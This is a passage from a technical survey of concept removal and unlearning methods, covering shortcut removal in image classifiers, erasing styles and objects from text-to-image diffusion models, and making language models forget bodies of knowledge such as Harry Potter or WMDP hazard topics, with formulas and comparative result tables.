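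The next table shows worst-group accuracy. Group DRO trains on whichever group has the highest loss and needs attribute labels for the training images.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Deep Concept Removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair | Gender | 79.7% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Water or land bird | Background | 85.5% | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.2% | 57.4% | 72.7% |
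| Striped digits | Stripes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |

The bird result is a clear failure. Klochkov and colleagues think low-level features such as backgrounds and colours are harder to remove. The gain on coloured digits was large but varied widely between runs. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It needs no concept dataset and did better on both the birds (86.0 percent) and the coloured digits (71.5 percent). All these methods still used some validation data with group labels to choose their settings.

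### Removing the main directions of the forget set

ESC, from Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, needs only the forget set and no training. It collects the forget set's activations as the columns of a matrix Z and factorises it as

Z = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. ESC drops the first few, keeps the rest as U_P, and replaces every activation a with U_P U_Pᵀa before the final layer. A variant, ESC-T, uses the labels to train a mask that removes individual entries of U instead of whole columns.

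Lee and colleagues mainly tested it on forgetting whole classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class's training images fell from 98.4 to 9.5 percent, while test accuracy on the other classes fell by one point. They then trained a new final layer on the edited activations from all classes, including the forgotten one. This layer recognised the forgotten class 8.5 percent of the time. The same test gave 41.3 percent for a model retrained without the class and 62 to 98 percent for nine other unlearning methods. ESC-T reduced the original classifier's accuracy on the class to zero, but a new final layer still recognised the class 29.5 percent of the time.

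Removing a shortcut is different because most of what the affected images contain should stay. ESC finds the strongest directions in the forget set without comparing that set with images that lack the attribute. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the general appearance of a chest X-ray and the second the hospital mark. X-rays with the mark are at (10, 1) and those without it are at (10, 0). The main direction of the marked X-rays points almost entirely along the first coordinate. Removing it moves the marked X-rays to (0, 0) and the others to about (0.1, −1). The general appearance is nearly gone, but the two groups are as easy to tell apart as before. Real activations vary more than this, but an engineer would need to compare marked and unmarked images in some way before using ESC on a shortcut.

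### Comparisons with scarce data

Many of these results come from experiments with plenty of validation images in which the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender made the test harder by using little data and keeping the shortcut in the validation set too. They compared the gradient penalty, P-ClArC, Group DRO, a method that retrains only the final layer on balanced data, and counterfactual knowledge distillation. The last method alters images just enough to change the classifier's prediction and adds them to the training data. For instance, if the prediction flips when only the hospital mark changes, the altered image keeps its original diagnosis as its label, and the classifier learns to ignore the mark.

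Counterfactual distillation improved accuracy most consistently. The methods based on explaining the network's decisions, including the gradient penalty and P-ClArC, generally did better than the other two. Bender helped develop counterfactual distillation, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

All the methods except counterfactual distillation needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get the labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. They also could not reliably choose settings such as the strength of a penalty, because there were so few images in which the shortcut failed.

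*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a way to find shortcut directions without attribute labels. On coloured digits, the directions it found correlated with colour, but suppressing them did not raise worst-group accuracy.

### Low sensitivity does not mean the attribute is gone

RR-ClArC provides the simplest proof that a classifier can stop relying on an attribute that its activations still encode. During fine-tuning, it freezes every layer up to the one where it measured h, because h would no longer be the attribute's direction if those layers changed. Only the layers above change, so the activations at that layer stay the same and a probe there predicts the attribute exactly as well as before. For example, suppose the activation is (disease, mark) and the final weights go from (1, 2) to (1, 0). The mark stops affecting the output but is still there as the second number. Training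 a new final layer on data from the same hospitals could bring the shortcut back.

A gradient also describes only small changes. Small changes to an X-ray's activation may not affect the output, even if the larger change caused by a different hospital's mark would. Gu and colleagues' measure covers larger changes, but it adds random noise to the mark's pixels, which is not the same as replacing the mark with another one.

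Training against probes changes the representation. Klochkov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from primary school teachers and removed gender from it. A linear probe at the last layer could then predict gender no better than chance. Gender still looked almost fully important when measured by the share of images with positive sensitivity to it, although the sensitivity itself had become small.

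As with LEACE, a nonlinear probe might still recover the attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the objective used to train against a probe can even favour a representation that still contains the unwanted attribute over one that does not.

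## Removing a style or an object from an image generator

A text-to-image generator is supposed to draw whatever the prompt describes. Removing a concept means some prompts must produce a different picture, and the engineer has to decide what that picture should be. Most methods change how the words in the prompt affect the picture.

### How a prompt steers the picture

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture. At each denoising step t, a network called the U-Net predicts the noise in the current compressed picture xₜ. The prediction is ε(xₜ, c, t) when the model receives a prompt c, and ε(xₜ, t) when the prompt is empty. Older versions typically take about 50 steps, while SDXL-Turbo takes one to four.

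A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector called its embedding, and cross-attention layers in the U-Net use these embeddings to shape the image. From the embedding cᵢ of token i, a layer computes a key, W_k cᵢ, and a value, W_v cᵢ. Each position in the image has a query vector. The better this query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds at that position, so keys control where a token affects the image and values control what it adds there.

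Guidance then exaggerates the effect of the prompt:

ε_guided = ε(xₜ, t) + α[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)].

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, and α is greater than 1. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for one number in the compressed picture with an empty prompt, and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". The contribution is 0.3, and with α = 7.5, a common setting, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

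### Steering away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverses this contribution. It fine-tunes the model towards

ε_new(xₜ, c, t) = ε_old(xₜ, t) − η[ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)],

where η sets the strength. The formula comes from dividing the old probability of each picture x by P(c | x)^η, which makes a picture less likely the more strongly the old model associates it with the concept. Bayes' rule turns this into a difference between two gradients of log-probability, and the noise predictions stand in for those gradients.

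In the example, η = 1 changes the prediction for "Van Gogh" to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the prediction for an empty prompt stays at 0.2, guidance produces 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. His name now moves the picture away from his style by as much as it used to move it closer. A model retrained without Van Gogh would probably treat his name as an unfamiliar word, so ESD's target differs from the retrained reference.

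During training, the copy being edited generates partly denoised pictures from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in each picture with and without the name, and the formula combines the two predictions into a training target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with one picture each.

The choice of which weights to train strongly affects what is removed. Cross-attention layers respond to words in the prompt, but other layers help to draw a car even when the prompt doesn't include the word "car". Training only the cross-attention weights (ESD-x) removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him, while training the other weights (ESD-u) also removes parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for objects and nudity.

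A larger η removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. In a test on erasing nudity, η = 1 removed 83 percent of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 percent, while η = 10 removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent.

### Replacing the concept with a broader one

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduces Concept Ablation, in which the engineer chooses what the model should draw instead of the removed concept. This replacement, called an anchor, is a broader or similar concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh or "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a famous cat. If the model predicts 0.3 for "painting" in the example above, it learns to predict 0.3 for "Van Gogh" too.

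To remove Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. For a style, they started from prompts about paintings and appended "in the style of" and the artist's name. The main version of the method adds noise to one of these pictures and minimises

‖ε(xₜ, anchor prompt, t) − ε(xₜ, target prompt, t)‖,

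holding the first term fixed so that only the response to the target prompt moves. A second version pairs the prompt for Grumpy Cat with pictures of random cats and trains in the usual way. It learned more slowly and did more harm to neighbouring concepts. Both versions also train on the anchor itself, because the words "Grumpy Cat" include "cat" and the edit could otherwise spoil all cats.

The method takes about five minutes per concept. Changing only the target's text embedding also worked, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could then make the model generate Grumpy Cat again. Changing the cross-attention weights was more robust to misspellings.

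The choice of anchor affects how well the method works. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a follow-up study, found that removal was weaker when the target was far from its anchor. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues against using one fixed neutral anchor for every concept.

### Solving for new weights directly

The matrices W_k and W_v multiply the text embeddings, so an engineer can redirect a word by solving for new matrices, without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this for a set E of concepts to edit and a set P to preserve. Their method, UCE, finds the W that minimises

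Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖².

To erase an artist, they set vᵢ* to the old output for "art". The first sum sends the artist's name to that output, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. The solution is

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, as an earlier method called TIME did, guarantees that an inverse exists. The edit takes less than a minute.

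Suppose embeddings were single numbers and W_old were 1. The target has embedding 1 and should now give 0, while a neighbour has embedding 0.5 and should keep giving 0.5. The formula gives W = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the target is only partly erased, at 0.2, and the neighbour is badly damaged, at 0.1. When embeddings consist of several numbers, a matrix can treat two concepts separately if their embeddings point in different directions. But the number of independent directions is limited, so editing a long list of concepts forces compromises.

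A related approach projects the target's directions out of the values. PARSE (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026, *To Erase, or Not to Erase*) first searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words that steer denoising in nearly the same way as the target. It then removes from those words' directions everything they share with words it should keep, and projects what remains out of the values. This protects neighbouring concepts, such as "fruit" when the target is "apple", but it also leaves whatever the target shares with them.

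*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a concept less likely from interfering with the model's internal guidance towards it. UCE seems closer to interference, since it changes what the prompt's words contribute and leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged. Prompts that suggest a concept without naming it may therefore still produce it.

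### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) leave the generator's weights unchanged and edit its activations as it generates an image. They train a sparse autoencoder on the output of one cross-attention block, a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. They use one block for styles and another for objects, because different blocks specialise in different aspects of a picture.

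To find the features for a concept, they compare pictures with and without it. If μᵢ is a feature's average activation, its score is

μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without).

A feature that accounts for 6 percent of all activation in cartoons and 1 percent elsewhere scores 0.05. Most features score close to zero. The method computes scores separately for each denoising step and selects the features that score above a threshold. Wherever a selected feature is more active than its average, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept much as ESD does.

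The edit can only be as precise as the features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that SAeUron is prone to feature splitting, in which one concept is spread across several features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, describe the opposite problem, in which related concepts share features. When they used SAeUron to remove only "dogs in cartoon style", flowers in cartoon style also got worse. Their autoencoder, SAEParate, adds a training term that makes feature patterns more alike for pictures of the same concept and less alike for pictures of different concepts. It treats cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers as different concepts even though they share a style.

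A separate autoencoder is as easy to switch off as a post-hoc eraser, and running it costs time. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, published in October, measured a 73 percent increase in SDXL-Turbo's drawing time with SAeUron. Their method uses the autoencoder only to prepare training data:

1. It scores the features in four blocks and selects the block that contains the highest-scoring one.
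2. It runs about 50 prompts for the concept and records what goes into that block.
3. It multiplies the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 in their experiments, and weaker features by proportionally less. Decoding the result gives a corrected output for the block.
4. It fine-tunes that one block to produce the corrected outputs for the concept and its old outputs for other prompts.

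The finished model needs no autoencoder. But this procedure doesn't specify what should replace the concept, and when Xiahou and colleagues removed nudity, the model sometimes left the whole person out of the image.

*ESSI* (Baker, November 2026) searches for features with less computation and without generating test pictures. A segmentation model marks which parts of each picture show the object, and only those parts count towards a feature's score. ESSI then looks for the smallest set of top-scoring features that lets a linear classifier tell the object from the background almost as well as it can with all of them. It suppresses these features just enough that a second classifier, applied to the block's activations, detects the object in at most 5 percent of the patches where it did before.

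### Cutting connections

*Forget-It-All*, which Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, designed for removing several concepts together, sets individual weights to zero. For the weight Wᵢⱼ that connects input j to output i, it computes

U = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖ · |cos(Xⱼ, Yᵢ)|,

where Xⱼ and Yᵢ are the activations of that input and output across the picture. U is large if the weight is large, its input is active, and the output follows the input. The method compares U for a prompt such as "a golf ball on the table" with U for "a table". It subtracts the average for the plain prompt, and also that prompt's standard deviation to filter out noise. Connections that score highly across many denoising steps form a mask for the golf ball.

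Zeroing every connection in any concept's mask would ruin the pictures, because some connections respond to nearly everything. The method therefore keeps connections that appear in more than a set share of the masks. With ten targets and a limit of 60 percent, for example, it would keep a connection that appears in seven masks and remove one that appears in only two. The rule suits unrelated targets, but if the targets were ten breeds of dog, it might keep the connections that draw dogs. In the experiments, the method removed less than 0.3 percent of the connections.

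### Results for styles

A style is harder to delimit than an object. A segmentation model can outline a church, but Van Gogh's brushwork covers the whole canvas, and other painters share parts of it. People also disagree about whether pictures share a style. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and another picture, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist averaged only 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. After ESD-x had removed the artist's style, pictures generated with the artist's name in the prompt averaged 1.12, so the style was gone as far as these viewers could tell.

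UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects drawn in each of 50 styles, makes style removal easier to score because the list of styles is fixed. After removing one style, testers use classifiers to count how often pictures meant to be in that style no longer show it, and how often the other 49 styles and the objects still appear when requested. Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron beat earlier methods on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues later reported that SAEParate did better still, most clearly when the target was one object in one style. Both studies used a generator fine-tuned on the benchmark's own pictures, which may make its styles unusually easy to separate.

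Xiahou and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from ordinary generators. In their results below, "removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer found his style. FID (Fréchet Inception distance) compares two sets of pictures and is used here to measure side effects on other pictures, so lower is better. ConceptPrune is an earlier method that disables neurons associated with the concept.

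| Method | SDXL, removed | SDXL, FID | Stable Diffusion 1.4, removed | Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.8% | 164.1 | 98.0% | 86.7 |
| UCE | 92.4% | 63.1 | 60.0% | 35.4 |
| ConceptPrune | 93.6% | 183.3 | 81.6% | 86.8 |
| SAeUron | 36.8% | 28.5 | 99.6% | 218.4 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 93.6% | 42.0 | 91.6% | 70.6 |

On SDXL, Concept Acupuncturist removed the style as well as any other method and did far less damage than most. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the choice of method depends on how much damage is acceptable. SAeUron's near-perfect score there means little, because the method also changed unrelated pictures drastically.

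The classifier is a weak point, since it missed Van Gogh's style in 58 percent of the pictures that the unedited SDXL-Turbo generated in a single step. With four steps, it missed the style in 8 percent. Xiahou and colleagues also saw strong suppression change the main subject of some pictures, and they recommend a milder setting for styles that affect the whole image.

Deng and colleagues used a different measure when they removed Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí together. They counted how often the edited model's picture had a lower CLIP score (a measure of how well a picture matches a text) than the original model's picture. The score was lower for 83 percent of prompts with *Forget-It-All*, 80 percent with ConceptPrune, 44 percent with UCE and 39 percent with ESD.

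These figures are hard to reconcile with the average scores, though. ESD's average fell from 42.1 to 33.6, so if only 39 percent of its pictures scored lower, those pictures must have lost more than 21 points each on average. The prompts also contained the titles of paintings, so a low score may mean that the picture lost its subject rather than its style.

### Results for objects

Objects are easier to score than styles, because a standard classifier can check whether a picture contains a French horn. The two methods from Gandikota's group were tested on the same ten objects, with one object erased at a time. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object and, in the last two columns, the other nine.

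| Erased object | Before erasure | After ESD-u | After UCE | Others after ESD-u | Others after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 65.4% | 77.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

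UCE did better on both counts, even without a list of concepts to preserve. ESD sometimes removed only a typical detail, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and left the rest of the object.

Churches and parachutes are now common test cases because they are difficult to remove. Xiahou and colleagues found that suppressing any one of the five most active church features left churches in the pictures, whereas suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity. The next table gives the share of pictures from which each object disappeared.

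| Method | Church, SDXL | Parachute, SDXL | Church, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Parachute, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| UCE | 2% | 34% | 62% | 62% |
| ConceptPrune | 42% | 76% | 28% | 26% |
| SAeUron | 20% | 48% | 98% | 92% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 64% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Concept Acupuncturist did best overall, since SAeUron scored high on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but again severely damaged other pictures. On SDXL-Turbo with four steps, Concept Acupuncturist removed only 46 percent of parachutes. ESD scored 83 percent on that test, but Xiahou and colleagues found its pictures abstract and cartoonish. UCE's results are much worse here than in its developers' own test, which suggests that they depend heavily on the prompts and the classifier.

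Tuning matters as much. Baker removed each of UnlearnCanvas's 20 objects from SDXL-Turbo and compared ways of choosing the features:

| Method and choice of strength | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| SAeUron, automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ESSI, by search | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SAeUron, by search | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

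The search tries many settings for each object and scores the resulting pictures. SAeUron removed 94 percent of targets using this search. On the same generator, Xiahou and colleagues got removal rates of at most 50 percent for churches and 34 percent for parachutes. These two objects are harder to remove than most, but careful tuning probably explains part of the gap.

ESSI's main advantage is that selecting features takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search. However, the 82.7 percent result also needed a search for the strength, which reduces the saving to about eightfold. The automatic setting was meant to hide the object from a classifier at the edited block, but it left about a third of the targets recognisable. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore a concept after the edit.

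### Removing many concepts at once

A company may receive removal requests from hundreds of artists. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest, and generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions. CLIP measures how well these pictures match their captions, and FID compares them with real photographs.

| Artists erased | CLIP (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
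|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Quality held up for removals of up to about 100 artists but had collapsed by 500. The test made large removals especially hard, because every artist added to the removal list came off the preservation list, leaving none to preserve at 1,000. But *SPEED* (2025) also shows mathematically that this kind of edit always causes some error on preserved concepts, and that the error builds up as the number of targets grows. SPEED's own method allows only changes that leave the preserved concepts' outputs alone. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces EMCID, which works out a new target for each concept separately and then spreads the closed-form edit over several layers. The paper uses it to edit up to 1,000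 concepts.

Even ten objects at once are too many for some methods. Deng and colleagues removed all ten objects used in the earlier test together. In a second experiment, they removed five and checked whether the model could still generate the other five. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects in the generated images. SalUn fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the forget set, and MACE combines closed-form edits with small add-on modules.

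| Method | Ten removed: targets | Five removed: targets | Five removed: other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 78.2% | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 58.2% | 41.1% | 78.1% |
| ESD | 38.6% | 26.6% | 72.2% |
| SalUn | 23.2% | 22.3% | 77.4% |
| UCE | 8.6% | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3% | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| *Forget-It-All* | 1.9% | 2.1% | 76.7% |

ESD averaged 12.6 percent when it erased the same objects one at a time, rather than 38.6 percent, though that test used a slightly older version of Stable Diffusion. Removing concepts one after another does not solve the problem, because later edits can bring back earlier targets. *Forget-It-All* removed the most and kept the other objects about as well as the gentler methods did. But Deng and colleagues report that with hundreds of targets it has to cut many more connections, and picture quality declines.

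Whether two removals interfere depends partly on where the model represents the concepts. Concept Acupuncturist edits nudity and Van Gogh's style in different blocks, so Xiahou and colleagues could put both edited blocks into one model. Both concepts stayed as well suppressed as before, but other pictures got somewhat worse. Church and parachute are in the same block, so the researchers had to train it twice, and the share of churches removed then dropped from 80 to 64 percent.

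## Training a language model to lose a body of knowledge

An image generator usually draws a concept because the prompt names or describes it. A language model can reveal what it learned about Harry Potter in many more ways, such as answering a question about Hogwarts, finishing a sentence about a scar or listing fictional schools. Engineers therefore fine-tune the model on text about the subject, and the methods differ mainly in what they train the model to do with that text.

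### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Ordinary training lowers −log π(y | x). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

L = average of log π(y | x).

Gradient ascent is meant to reverse the original training, but log π has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely. The updates are also strongest where they are least needed. A model computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on the text the model predicts best, and keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength after the model has stopped predicting that text.

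Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, say that gradient ascent can lead to catastrophic collapse, which leaves a model writing gibberish. They studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A version of Llama-2-7B is fine-tuned on all the authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, retraining a reference model without the forgotten ones takes little compute. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the data, gradient ascent came closest to the reference model at the sixth step and then got much worse. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied from case to case.

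### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues slow the collapse by changing the loss. Their starting point is a common method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones:

L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

Here π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text, and β is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

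w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

At the start π equals π_ref, so w is 1. With β = 1, w drops to 0.18 when π has fallen to a tenth of π_ref, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. A smaller β makes w fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

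When forgetting 5 percent of the TOFU data, only NPO-based methods gave results that did not differ significantly from the retrained model's in a statistical test. At 10 percent, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set achieved this while keeping the model useful. Giving more weight to the retain set also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the retain set preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model does.

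TOFU is a favourable test, though, because the forget set contains all the model's training text about the authors. Removing that text's influence is untraining in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense, which is not an option for biology or the Harry Potter books.

### Substitute text: Who's Harry Potter

NPO also shares gradient ascent's fault of penalising every token of the forget text, including the many that have nothing to do with the subject. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) had already illustrated the problem. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". If the model gives high probability to both "Ron" and "Hermione" as Harry's best friend, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" more likely.

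Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to make the predictions it would have made if it had never been trained on the books. They estimated these generic predictions in two ways and combined the estimates.

The first way is to train a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model steers even vague prompts towards Harry Potter, so a token whose logit rises probably belongs to the subject. For each token they compute

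v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original),

where v is the logit and α is 5. Suppose the original and reinforced logits are 5 and 6 for "Ron", 4.5 and 5.2 for "Hermione", and 2 and 1.5 for "some". The generic logits are then 0, 1 and 2, and "some" wins. The formula fails when the original model is already almost certain, since further training then hardly changes its logits. It can also fail if the reinforced model prefers "Hermione" where the original preferred "Ron", because lowering only "Hermione" makes "Ron" more likely.

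The second way is to replace the books' distinctive expressions with ordinary ones. GPT-4 identified about 1,500 such expressions and suggested replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model's predictions on the rewritten text became the training targets for the unaltered text. The model thus learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would if the sentence were about any boy called Jon. Without further changes, this also teaches the model that a character called Harry introduces himself as Jon, so Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the loss.

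Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for its original training. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 percent to zero. A score for how much the model's completions revealed about the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven general tests fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Some knowledge of the books still leaked, as when the model put Hogwarts on a list of fictional schools.

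Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to test it. In response, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing Harry Potter is "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes an unlearned model that readily gave facts about the books when asked in Russian. The clearest evidence is in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), in which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues gave the published model four-choice questions about the books. It got 58.6 percent right, compared with 66.4 percent before unlearning. Fine-tuning had mostly suppressed the knowledge by teaching the model not to bring the subject up.

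### The WMDP questions and RMU

Substitute text suits a fantasy series full of invented names. Eldan and Russinovich doubted it would work as well for non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms and more abstract ideas. Safety researchers care most about non-fiction subjects.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for such subjects and an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. A model that guesses at random scores 25 percent on average.

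Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), needs no substitute text because it trains activations instead of words. It picks a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. With h as the activation at one chosen layer and h_old as the original model's activation there, the loss is

L = average over forget text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h − h_old‖².

The first term pushes the activation for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector of length c. The second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive little usable information from hazardous text, however a question is worded.

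On Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 64.4 to 30.5 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by only one point. But the model wrote nonsense on hazardous topics. The sizes of its activations stayed abnormal through all the later layers, and the researchers think this made its writing incoherent.

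RMU also seems to need careful tuning. On Mistral-7B, the best settings Gandikota and colleagues found reduced the MMLU score from 59.7 to 27.1 percent, close to what guessing would get. They used the model Li and colleagues had trained for Zephyr but had to search for settings on the other models, so a longer search might have found better ones.

### ELM: the model as its own classifier

NPO gives the model no target for what to write instead, and RMU gives it a meaningless one. Gandikota and colleagues propose Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which computes a sensible target from the model itself.

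A language model can act as a classifier. If a text becomes more likely after the prefix "written by an expert in this subject", the model in effect classifies it as expert writing. ELM uses an expert prefix and a novice prefix. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote a text are proportional to the text's probability after the novice prefix divided by its probability after the expert prefix. ELM multiplies the original probability of each next token by this ratio:

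P_new ∝ P_original · (P_novice / P_expert)^η.

The strength η controls how far the target moves. The formula closely resembles the one used in ESD, the image-generator method that Gandikota also helped develop.

Suppose there are three possible next tokens and η is 1. Token A is the technical term an expert would use.

| Token | Original | Expert | Novice | Original × novice ÷ expert | New target |
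|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 1.54. Token A falls from the most likely to the least likely, and the probability it loses goes to words a novice would find natural. With η at 500, as in the experiments, the target in this example would put nearly all the probability on C, because C has the largest ratio, 4. Even a very unlikely token could get nearly all the probability if its ratio were the largest, which may be why Gandikota and colleagues found some of the resulting text incoherent.

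Training combines three losses, each with its own weight:

- The erasing loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on forget text and the new target.
- The retaining loss is the cross-entropy between its predictions on retain text and the original model's predictions.
- The fluency loss uses the formula to write continuations of prompts about the subject, then trains the model to produce them.

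The fluency loss is included because training the model on a good target for each token of an existing text doesn't ensure that it can write a coherent passage of its own. The continuations begin with a stock remark that the topic is harmful and that it would be more fun to discuss something else.

ELM trains a low-rank adapter for each chosen weight matrix W instead of training all the weights. The adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Earlier research had traced factual knowledge to the early and middle layers, and ELM worked best on Zephyr when applied to layers 4 to 7. Training those layers without the rank limit erased slightly more knowledge but cut the MMLU score to 45.2 percent.

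The table compares ELM with RMU and with RepNoise, which combines gradient ascent with adding noise to the activations. The edited model answers WMDP questions in up to 500 tokens, and reverse perplexity measures how unlikely that text is under a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B. Lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
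| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RepNoise | 29.7% | 37.7% | 53.3% | 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
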